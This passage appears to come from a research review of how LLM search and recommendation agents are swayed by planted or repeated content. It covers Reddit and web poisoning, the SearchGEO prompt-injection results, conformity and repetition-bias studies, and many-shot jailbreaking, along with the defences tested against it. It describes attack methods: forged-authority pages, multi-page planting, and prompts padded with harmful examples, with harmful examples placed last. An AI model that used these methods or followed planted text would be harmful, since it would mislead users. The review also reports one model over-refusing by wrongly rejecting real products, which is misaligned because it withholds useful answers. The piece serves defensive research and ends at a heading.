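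However, getting an agent to mention something is a smaller effect than getting it to choose that thing. In one example, the report listed an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin after several real ones. A request for good restaurants is like the question of whether anyone has reported a leak, because one item can add a name without outweighing the other items. An agent that had to pick a single restaurant would probably have been harder to influence.

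All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, since that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. They examined the agents' sources instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

Detectors that look for unnatural text did little against the planted lines, because those lines read more smoothly than genuine comments. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because an altered report closely resembled the clean report on the same question. Blocking eight sites with user-written content stops the attack on those sites, and it lowered one system's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the researchers doubt that this score captures what a report loses without users' first-hand experience.

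After an early draft drew press coverage, moderators of forums on medical supplements said people were already planting content to influence AI answers. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements. The agent received the altered text in 99 runs and named a non-existent compound in 46, or 10% of the total. Zhang said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that the models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Reddit replied that it had been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years.

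### SearchGEO and the difference between one page and three

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly compared instructions with false claims. Its test, SearchGEO, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer software. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones, making 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service, even with a general caution attached.

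The overall success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Those figures combine four attacks that altered one page in the search results with two that replaced three pages. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the one-page attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time and the three-page attacks 69.3%. The three-page attacks accounted for 61 of the 83 successes against that model.

| Model | One page, hidden instruction | One page, hidden claim | One page, forged authority | Three pages | All attacks |
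|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 28.4% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 22.7% | 47.7% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.3% | 4.5% | 25.0% | 60.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 69.3% | 31.4% |
| Average of all 13 models | 0.3% | 2.4% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 13.4% |

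The last column also includes a fourth one-page attack, which altered only the short summary in the search results and succeeded 1.2% of the time on average.

Hidden instructions hardly ever worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden false claims succeeded in eight of 44 cases, while hidden instructions in the same position succeeded in one. A single page posing as an authoritative source was more effective still, fooling 11 of the 13 models at least once. An agent can therefore pass a prompt-injection test and still be vulnerable to one false item.

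Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages in their tests of Gemini 3 Flash. One page succeeded in 39% of cases, two pages from different apparent sources in 55%, and three in 77%. Repeating the same source made little difference. A tester who tried only three pages might have attributed the whole 77% to apparent agreement between sources, although a single page succeeded about half as often.

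An attack can influence answers even when 0% of them recommend the product. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim. Eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 264 answers moved substantially without recommending the product. Across all the models, 9.6% of the answers that had resisted the forged authority also moved substantially.

A one-item test should use the complete agent, because the instructions and software around the model also affect the result. Adding a warning to Gemini 3 Flash's instructions cut the success rate of hidden claims from 18.2% to zero, but only reduced the forged authority's from 27.3% to 25.0%. Running the same model in the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, raised the forged authority's success rate to 59.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, that setup lowered it from 22.7% to 11.4%.

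### When a lone claim wins

An agent is most likely to accept a false claim when nothing else it reads bears on that claim. Suppose an agent reads 500 reviews of a kettle, and only one mentions how the maker handles warranty claims. If that review is hostile and someone asks about the warranty, all of the relevant evidence is hostile, and the other 499 reviews contain nothing to contradict it. An invented product always creates this situation, because no honest customer has reviewed it.

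The model's own knowledge can help it resist a hostile item, though only on some subjects. In SearchGEO, the forged authority succeeded in 2.1% of finance cases and 7.0% of health cases, but in 23.8% of both legal and consumer software cases. This is possibly because models know the standard advice on investing or diabetes well, but know nothing that contradicts claims about an unfamiliar legal service or password manager. In the Reddit study, agents that received the planted line named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. This is weak evidence, since there were only about 16 questions per topic.

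This protection can be narrow. GPT-5.4 mini resisted all 176 one-page attacks in the main test while searching very little, so Chen and colleagues suspected that it relied on what it already knew. When they then asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a recent product, it accepted an invented add-on in all 12 one-page attacks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every invented add-on, but it also gave no useful answer for any of the ten clean sets of search results. In eight of those cases, it wrongly denied that OpenClaw or a real add-on for it was legitimate. The model would still get a perfect score on a test that included only hostile items.

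More searching can help if it turns up independent evidence. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents by planting many pages, rather than just one, about invented brands. Agents that could choose their searches resisted the brands better in their final answers than models given a fixed set of pages. Instructions to be cautious made the agents check claims more often, but agents that had already accepted a brand rarely dropped it after checking.

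There may be no independent evidence about a new product. A single honest page about a real product can look exactly like a planted page about a fake one, so an agent that must either recommend or reject the product will sometimes be wrong. The agent can instead name the product, state that the claim rests on a single page, and leave the product out of the ranking until another source confirms the claim.

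## How a model weighs repeated and agreeing items

A second page confirms a claim only if its author had evidence other than the first page. Counting each item as one vote gives a copied review as much weight as an original one. In experiments, LLMs have sometimes done better than a vote by working out which items share an origin, and sometimes worse by responding to the amount of text.

### What agreement should be worth

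Suppose a kettle is as likely to leak as not, and each reviewer is right about leaks 65% of the time. The first report of a leak multiplies the odds by 65/35, or about 1.86, and every further independent report multiplies them by 1.86 again. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + n × log(r / (1 − r))

Here r is the chance that a report is right, and n is the number of independent reports that agree. If r is 65%, one report raises the probability that the kettle leaks from 50% to 65%, three raise it to 86%, and ten to 99.8%. But if one customer posts the same report ten times, the probability should stay at 65%. If a competitor would have posted the reports whether or not the kettle leaked, they are not evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%.

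Most sets of items lie somewhere in between. Customers may have bought kettles from the same faulty batch, or read each other's reviews before writing, so they tend to be wrong together. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If every item has an error variance of σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of n items has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent items has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives m, the number of independent items that would be just as informative:

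effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 items have an effective sample size of 1.98, so they count as about two independent items. A million such items would still count as about two, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 100 items to about nine. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler.

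Texts often share an origin even when nobody is attacking. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they labelled were agency stories, syndicated pieces, or articles shared between outlets with the same owner. An agent that treated every repeated text as hostile would discard a lot of ordinary journalism.

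### When the model knows how the reports are related

Shao and colleagues tested whether models can do this arithmetic. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources, which made three reports each. Every report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so each puzzle had an exact solution. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and one if they always match. (The formula above gives slightly different values in the middle, because it assumes normally distributed errors.)

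Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without its reasoning mode, gave the three agreeing reports a combined weight of 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 at the four levels of correlation. At the last level the reports were effectively copies, so it counted the same evidence almost three times. Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave the copies combined weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often repeated the probability it had started with.

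Telling the model to count each source once nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies. But Opus and Sol followed the instruction even when the reports were independent, and so threw away good evidence. Their mean squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

The best models can evidently discount dependent evidence when they know how dependent it is, but reviews and web pages seldom come with that information. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words, without numbers. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, although neither had enough information to match it reliably.

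### Two sources or the same text twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, examined what models do without such guidance. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented subjects such as people, buildings and products. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. They attributed each table to an invented source, asked 13 open models which version was correct, and measured how much the sources shifted the probability of each answer. They presented every pair in both orders.

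The models fairly consistently gave the most weight to government agencies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 models also gave more weight to newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. An academic title, age or gender made little difference.

The researchers then set one government table against a table from social media users, presented in three ways: two users each posted it, it appeared once with both users named above it, or one user posted it twice. Each figure below is the average shift in percentage points, compared with one user posting the table once.

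| | One user | Two users |
|---|---|---|
| Table appears once | starting point | 6.2 |
| Table appears twice | 30.0 | 33.9 |

When two users posted the same table separately, every model switched to the social media version. Most of this apparent majority effect came from repeating the text, not from adding a second user. Putting both users' names over a single table moved the models by only 6.2 points, and they mostly stayed with the government's version. Repeating the table without adding a user moved them by 30 points. Schuster and colleagues call this repetition bias, in which a claim gains weight because it appears again, with no new independent source.

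A second account therefore gave an attacker little more influence than a second post from the first account. An operator could remove most of the attacker's advantage by merging identical texts and listing the names above one copy. But real agreement would lose influence too, since the models would give little weight to a second person's confirmation of the claim.

Schuster and colleagues also tried an instruction that included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources. Training worked better for Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They trained a copy of it to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original answered them without the repetition, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In contests between a government table and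 one without a source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The improvement carried over to types of source not in the training data.

The set-up probably exaggerates the problem for a modern agent. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning, about invented facts they had no prior knowledge of. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and all of them are old by late-2026 standards. Most models still seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option.

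### From one report to ten copies

Measuring how influence grows with volume takes more than two copies. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by one, three, five or ten identical reports from different invented outlets. The table shows how often each model judged the claim true.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words |
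|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

For the two small models, almost all the influence came from the first three reports, and ten copies persuaded them less often than three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% of the claims when the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. Part of the drop came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but even excluding those, phi4 accepted only 61% at ten copies. A single report convinced Gemini 2.5 Flash almost every time.

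Rewording made the reports more persuasive to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports. An attacker can easily reword a text with an LLM, so different wording is weak evidence of different authors.

These results partly conflict with the source-preference study. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one outlet. Yet in the source-preference study, the same model was among the 13 that favoured a table posted twice by a single user. In that study models chose between two versions, whereas here they judged a single claim. How much the number of sources affects a model's judgment may depend on how the operator phrases the question.

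A note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story barely changed Llama's and phi4's judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including the true ones. It had accepted 64% of the false claims when given one report and no note, so correctly discounting the copies would have lowered its acceptance of false claims only to about 64%.

Prior knowledge partly protected the models from false claims. When a claim contradicted facts they knew, three copies of it raised acceptance from 6–7% to between 16% and 31% for the three larger models. But the same resistance applied to true news, and Metales and colleagues found that the models rejected most reports of real changes to facts they had learned.

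### Seven wrong answers

Items sometimes agree without containing any evidence, as when seven people give the same rating and no reason. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such agreement since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked volunteers to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers gave the same wrong answer about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

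Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models, with tasks ranging from line lengths to science questions and logic puzzles. They retested each model only on questions it had answered correctly on its own, this time showing it seven identical, scripted wrong answers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. A majority vote among the seven scripted answers and a model's own first answer would have been wrong every time.

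Group labels changed this rate considerably. In some runs, the prompt divided the participants into humans and AI assistants, into model families, or into an arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The table gives averages over the three kinds of label. In the last two rows, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer.

| Peers | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
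|---|---|---|
| All seven wrong | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| One correct peer, same group as the majority | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| One correct peer, from the opposite group | 21.4% | 5.2% |

A correct answer from an outsider made the models more likely to side with their own group's wrong answer. The meaningless colours caused the most distrust. When all seven wrong answers came from the other colour, the models adopted them only 4.2% of the time. An unverified statement that the peers were "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, and a statement that they were not lowered it to 6.2%. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, similarly warn that small changes to the social setting could change which speakers have influence, and found large differences between models.

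People who submit reviews or comments usually describe themselves, so an attacker can choose the labels as well as the content. Hostile agents that send their answers to one deciding agent could also choose both. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. Soffer and colleagues point out that operators often limit reasoning to save money.

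### Answers the model already finds plausible

The newest models also move towards a majority's answer, but only if that answer is plausible to them. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to show which words it favoured. It then chose from a set of words, first with no other information and then with a note that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

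A single participant giving a word the model sometimes wrote on its own raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, a word the model had never written gained 30 points if its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite word and 24 if it was somewhat related. The participants had no effect if the meaning was far off, even though the word fitted the gap. For every kind of word that shifted at all, going from five participants to ten changed the average shift by less than three points, and GPT-6 Sol shifted slightly less with ten than with five.

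These sentences have no single right answer, so going along with the group was often harmless. Deferring to others on whether destruction is "relentless" or "ruthless" is much less serious than accepting a false safety report. Still, the test shows that a claim's initial plausibility can matter more than whether five or ten people repeat it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the same dependence on plausibility in more than ten million trials with 12 models. They measured how probable a model considered an answer, then presented that answer as the output of a tool or the opinion of a user. A simple rule described the result:

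final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the new evidence

Under Bayes' rule, w would be 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65, which means that the models gave their initial view too little weight once outside evidence arrived. If a model initially considers an answer 100 times less likely than the alternative, these values of w shrink the odds against that answer to between 2.5 to 1 and 20 to 1, before counting the effect of the evidence itself. An implausible claim still needs supporting evidence to overcome the model's initial doubt, but far less than it should.

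Checking a false claim doesn't always stop a model from accepting it. In some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence.

### A casual remark and an executive order

A crowd's size or rank may hardly matter once a model detects a norm. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had 20 LLM agents discuss policies such as a return to the office. The prompt gave 16 of them a private objection. Across eight models, those agents left their objection out of their public statements 64% to 94% of the time.

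The policies had five levels of backing, from a few people mentioning an idea casually to a mandate from a chief executive or government. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% and was highest for the casual remarks. A pooled statistical test found differences between the levels, but conformity did not rise steadily with stronger backing, and six of the eight models showed no significant effect individually. Conformity also showed no trend as the group grew from 10 agents to 40, though YS tested this only on GPT-4o-mini.

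This is weak evidence about judgment. The prompt gave the objectors their beliefs and the goal of fitting in. When it left out that goal and the hint that others supported the policy, conformity fell to between 52% and 92%. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conforming. An agent that avoids open disagreement in a meeting might still write an accurate verdict in private.

In another part of the experiment, an agent broke ranks and tried to bring out the hidden objections. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were persuaded more often by a vague claim of support than by an exact and much larger number. With GPT-4o, saying that several people privately shared the agent's concerns started a wave of open objection in 64% of discussions, compared with 25% for saying that 80% of the group had objected in an anonymous poll. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 47% and 36%.

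### How the curves fit together

In most of these experiments, influence rises steeply with the first few agreeing items, then levels off or even falls, and its overall strength depends on how plausible the claim already is to the model. Influence began to level off at around three copies for the small models and around five participants for the frontier models. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that pieces of evidence arriving one after another had less combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. The influence of examples that demonstrate a behaviour instead follows a power law and can keep growing for much longer.

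One older result looks like an exception. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) placed a model in a group with six peers and varied how many of them agreed. In one version, the majority had been wrong in earlier discussions but was right in the current one. Llama 3 70B's conformity rate rose from 32.6% when three peers agreed to 69.9% when all six did, with an especially large jump from five to six. Adding the sixth peer also removed the last dissenter, so that jump may reflect unanimity rather than the size of the majority. In another version, the majority had been right before but was now wrong, and Qwen2 72B conformed more when five peers agreed than when six did.

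A careful reader's confidence should level off somewhat as agreeing reports accumulate. In the earlier example, reviewers are right 65% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that a single party wrote all the reports and would have written the same thing whatever the truth, five unanimous reports raise the probability of a leak from 50% to 89%. Ten raise it to only 70%, and 20 leave it at about 50%. Reviewers who are wrong 35% of the time will hardly ever agree 20 times in a row, so a single author becomes the more likely explanation. If reviewers were right 95% of the time, agreement would be less surprising, and it would take many more unanimous reports before the probability of a leak began to fall.

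This reasoning probably didn't cause the decline that the two small models showed at ten copies, because a note stating outright that the copies shared one source had no effect on those models.

### Where a model and a vote disagree

A majority vote can absorb more hostile items as the number of honest ones grows, but a model may not be able to. Suppose each side's influence stops growing at about five items. Five hostile reviews could then carry as much weight as 50 honest ones, though they make up only 9% of the total. A majority vote would hold until the hostile share reached 50%, if the honest reviewers were unanimous. The same plateau would also limit the attacker, who would gain little by adding 500 more reviews. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments set a handful of hostile items against dozens of honest ones.

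In other cases a model may be safer than a vote count. An attacker can win a vote with enough copies of any claim, however absurd, but ten participants could not move a frontier model towards a word whose meaning was far from that of the word it favoured. A plausible false claim, such as a report of a leaking kettle, would probably sway the model more easily.

Soffer and colleagues found that an extra correct answer sometimes helped the wrong side when the peer who gave it carried the wrong group label, which can't happen in a vote. An operator therefore can't safely assume that adding honest submissions will always move a model's verdict toward them.

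Finally, unlike a vote count, a model's answer may not show how closely divided the items were. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory statements, such as different names for a newspaper's editor, in collections of news articles. GPT-5.2 gave one name without mentioning the other in all 2,400 queries with about 1,000 words of text, and in 2,385 with about 25,000 words. The prompt asked for only a name, but in smaller tests without that restriction, most contradictions still went unmentioned. To learn whether the items were unanimous or evenly split, the operator has to ask for any disagreement explicitly.

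## What many-example prompts show about volume

In the experiments on repetition bias, most of the influence came from the first few agreeing items. In many-example prompts, by contrast, examples of a behaviour can keep adding influence into the hundreds. Those prompts differ from a pile of reviews in important ways, so the finding may not mean that an attacker with enough reviews could shift any agent's judgment.

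Many-example prompts rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually supply the French without being told to translate.

### The power law

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, showed that in-context learning can override safety training. They filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then measured how likely the model was to comply with a new one. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The models are long out of date, but the relationship between the number of examples, n, and their effect is still useful:

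average of −log(probability of the harmful response) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is zero when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is the lower limit. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, follow the same kind of law.

The table uses invented values (C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0) to show the diminishing returns.

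| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the response | Gain per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | – |
| 4 | 2 | 13.5% | 3.9 points |
| 16 | 1 | 36.8% | 1.9 points |
| 64 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.5 points |
| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 0.09 points |

Every example in these prompts was harmful, so the law has no term for honest items. We therefore can't use it to predict whether 50 hostile reviews would have the same effect among 5,000 honest ones as they would alone.

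### Later tests and defences

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) reproduced the many-shot results on Llama 3.1 8B and found that behaviour followed an S-curve, changing slowly, then suddenly, then levelling off. A test with only a few examples could therefore show almost no effect, even if a few more would produce a large one. However, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) found that attack success rates fell over some ranges as examples were added, and that prompt length mattered more than the number of examples.

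Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made harmful responses less likely at the outset but did not slow the effect of added examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after such training.

More targeted training did better. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the power law on the same model, then trained it on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained a long run of bad examples followed by an appropriate response. The training largely flattened the curve and nearly eliminated harmful responses on the longest prompts they tested, which had up to 48 examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. Screening the prompt before the model reads it can work too. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*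 (2024) reports one case in which screening reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were only slightly susceptible to many-example prompts. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report attack success rates below 5% against OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on a set of harmful requests. The rate reached 25% on a reworded set, but it was often unclear whether answering those requests broke the rules.

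### Mixing harmful and benign examples

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how the share of hostile input matters. They gave seven models eight examples each and varied how many were harmful. In the benign examples, the assistant responded as a safe model would. The table shows how often the models then complied with a harmful request in the text-only attacks, along with results from a separate test with no benign examples.

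| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| 2 harmful, 6 benign | 12.2% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| 4 harmful, 4 benign | 28.6% | 30.1% | 36.9% |
| 6 harmful, 2 benign | 34.8% | 36.1% | 46.0% |
| 8 harmful | 35.7% | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| 4 harmful | 29.2% | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| 12 harmful | 46.9% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

Because the total stayed at eight examples, the number of harmful examples and their share rose together. The last two rows help to separate their effects. Adding four benign examples to four harmful ones halved the harmful share but lowered the average success rate by only about five points. Tripling the harmful examples from four to 12, with the share fixed at 100%, raised the rate by almost 18 points. Both the count and the share mattered, but the count mattered more in this range.

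With two harmful examples among eight, the success rate was about the same as with none. This is partly because two examples do little even on their own. When the examples were spread over several conversation turns, two harmful examples alone gave a success rate of 28.8% against Qwen3-VL 8B, and adding six benign ones reduced it to 24.6%.

These figures need independent confirmation. The models sometimes complied without any examples because the researchers had also altered the final request to weaken refusals. In the published results for image attacks, the standard deviations at a 25% harmful share match those with no examples to two decimal places for all seven models. Separate runs would almost never produce this, so one set may be a copying error.

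### Evidence for one of two modes

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues explain their results by treating the model as if it were in either a safe or a harmful mode. It starts out strongly inclined towards the safe one. Each example then acts as evidence about which mode applies, and Bayes' rule reweights the two. This is posterior reweighting, and in its simplest form the evidence adds up:

log-odds of harmful mode = starting log-odds + a × harmful examples − b × benign examples

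Here a and b are the average weights of one harmful and one benign example. If the starting odds against the harmful mode are R to 1, the two modes become equally likely when

harmful examples = (log R + b × benign examples) / a

The attacker has to overcome the model's initial resistance once, then outweigh each benign example. With invented values of R = 100, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the requirement grows as follows:

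| Benign examples | Harmful examples needed | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 15 | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 510 | 33.8% |

In a small pool, the attacker mostly has to overcome the initial resistance, which takes a roughly fixed number of examples. In a large pool, the requirement approaches a fixed share of the examples, b/(a + b), which is one third here. It would be one half if harmful and benign examples had equal weight, as in a majority vote. In the experiment, two harmful examples and six benign ones roughly cancelled out on average. That would make one harmful example worth about three benign ones and put the limit near 25%. This is a rough estimate from prompts with only eight examples, and the weights don't seem to be constant. For GPT-5.4, six benign examples almost cancelled two harmful ones, but four benign examples barely reduced the effect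 of four harmful ones.

The researchers also fitted an S-curve to some of their results and used it to predict the rest, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. But that curve had separate terms for the number of harmful examples and their share, unlike the formula they derived from the theory. Its accuracy is therefore stronger evidence that the effect follows an S-curve than that the theory's formula is correct.

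In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones, which were helpful answers to harmless requests. More benign examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with a harmful request. The extra benign examples made no significant difference to OLMo 3.1 32B, and made GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more likely to comply.

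Dilution also had diminishing returns. According to Dai and Patel's fitted curve, the first 31 benign examples halve the odds that Gemma complies, but halving them again would take almost 1,000 more. If the effect of adding harmful examples diminishes more slowly than this, the share of harmful examples an attacker needs keeps falling as the pool grows.

The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, Gemma's compliance rate was 35 percentage points higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The gap was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. When Zhang, Mistry and colleagues appended five benign examples to prompts with eight harmful ones, the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 53.1% to 36.5%, though the model's average score on ordinary tasks also fell, from 72.1 to 70.3. Benign examples may have worked better in this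 defence than in the ratio experiment because they came last.

### From examples to reviews

The examples in these prompts imitate the model's own past answers, whereas reviews reach an agent as material written by others. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that developers train chat models to treat text differently depending on its source. Text marked as the assistant's shows how the model should behave, while user messages and tool output may contain anything. When the researchers assumed an operator had stripped the genuine source markers from the prompt and attackers had to imitate them, added examples had less effect in three of four datasets. The evidence is mixed, however, because Anil and colleagues had found that changing the markers did not slow the effect of added examples.

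A model can also pick up a pattern from text it should treat only as data. In some arithmetic tests, Zaremba and colleagues put examples of wrong answers in a passage they had told the model to ignore. The model still sometimes copied the pattern, and did so more often as the passage grew longer. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell towards zero.

Scoring reviews one after another in a single conversation more closely resembles a many-shot prompt, because the conversation includes the agent's own past answers. If the first 50 reviews are hostile and the agent rates the product poorly each time, it might continue the pattern when it reaches an honest review. None of these studies tested this.

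Another difference is that the harmful examples change a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs. A model that explains how to pick a lock after 200 examples has learned nothing new about locks. Someone who asks an agent whether a kettle leaks wants a correct answer, and the same number of reports of leaks can justify different answers depending on how many other reviews there are.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested beliefs more directly. They showed seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip. The researchers then measured how much probability each model assigned to the answer "heads". If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability is

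(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 25 heads in 100 flips, the correct estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is 25.5%. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, so they responded to the share of heads. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. An agent that overshoots could become nearly certain after seeing only a modest majority of hostile reviews. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and all seven models are old, so current agents may do better.

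Most many-example prompts don't contain a majority of honest examples, and the benign examples in Dai and Patel's study didn't contradict the harmful ones, whereas a satisfied customer's review contradicts a false report of a leak. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested direct contradictions in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. Models had to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for, from up to eight examples. Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct, a hostile share of 12.5%. When Qwen3 4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

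A majority vote among the eight examples would have ignored the corrupted one. These models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to frontier agents. But the result shows that a model may not follow the uncorrupted examples even when they are the majority in its context.

The power law's numbers don't carry over to reviews either, so the 256 examples that worked on Claude 2.0 don't indicate how many false reviews an agent can tolerate. The mixed prompts are more informative. They show that the number of hostile examples and their share of the prompt can have separate effects, and that honest material may dilute hostile material strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on the model. An agent that tolerates 10% false reviews among 20 may therefore not tolerate 10% among 2,000, even if it reads them all.

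## Measured effects of the hostile share on search and recommendation agents

Because an agent reads only part of its pool, an attacker needs items that the search will return, not a large share of the pool. If the model reads the k best matches, and the attacker has written M items that match the query better than any honest item does, then

hostile share of the context = min(M, k) / k

This formula does not include the size of the pool. Five well-matched items fill all five places whether the pool holds a thousand items or ten million.

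### From the pool to the context

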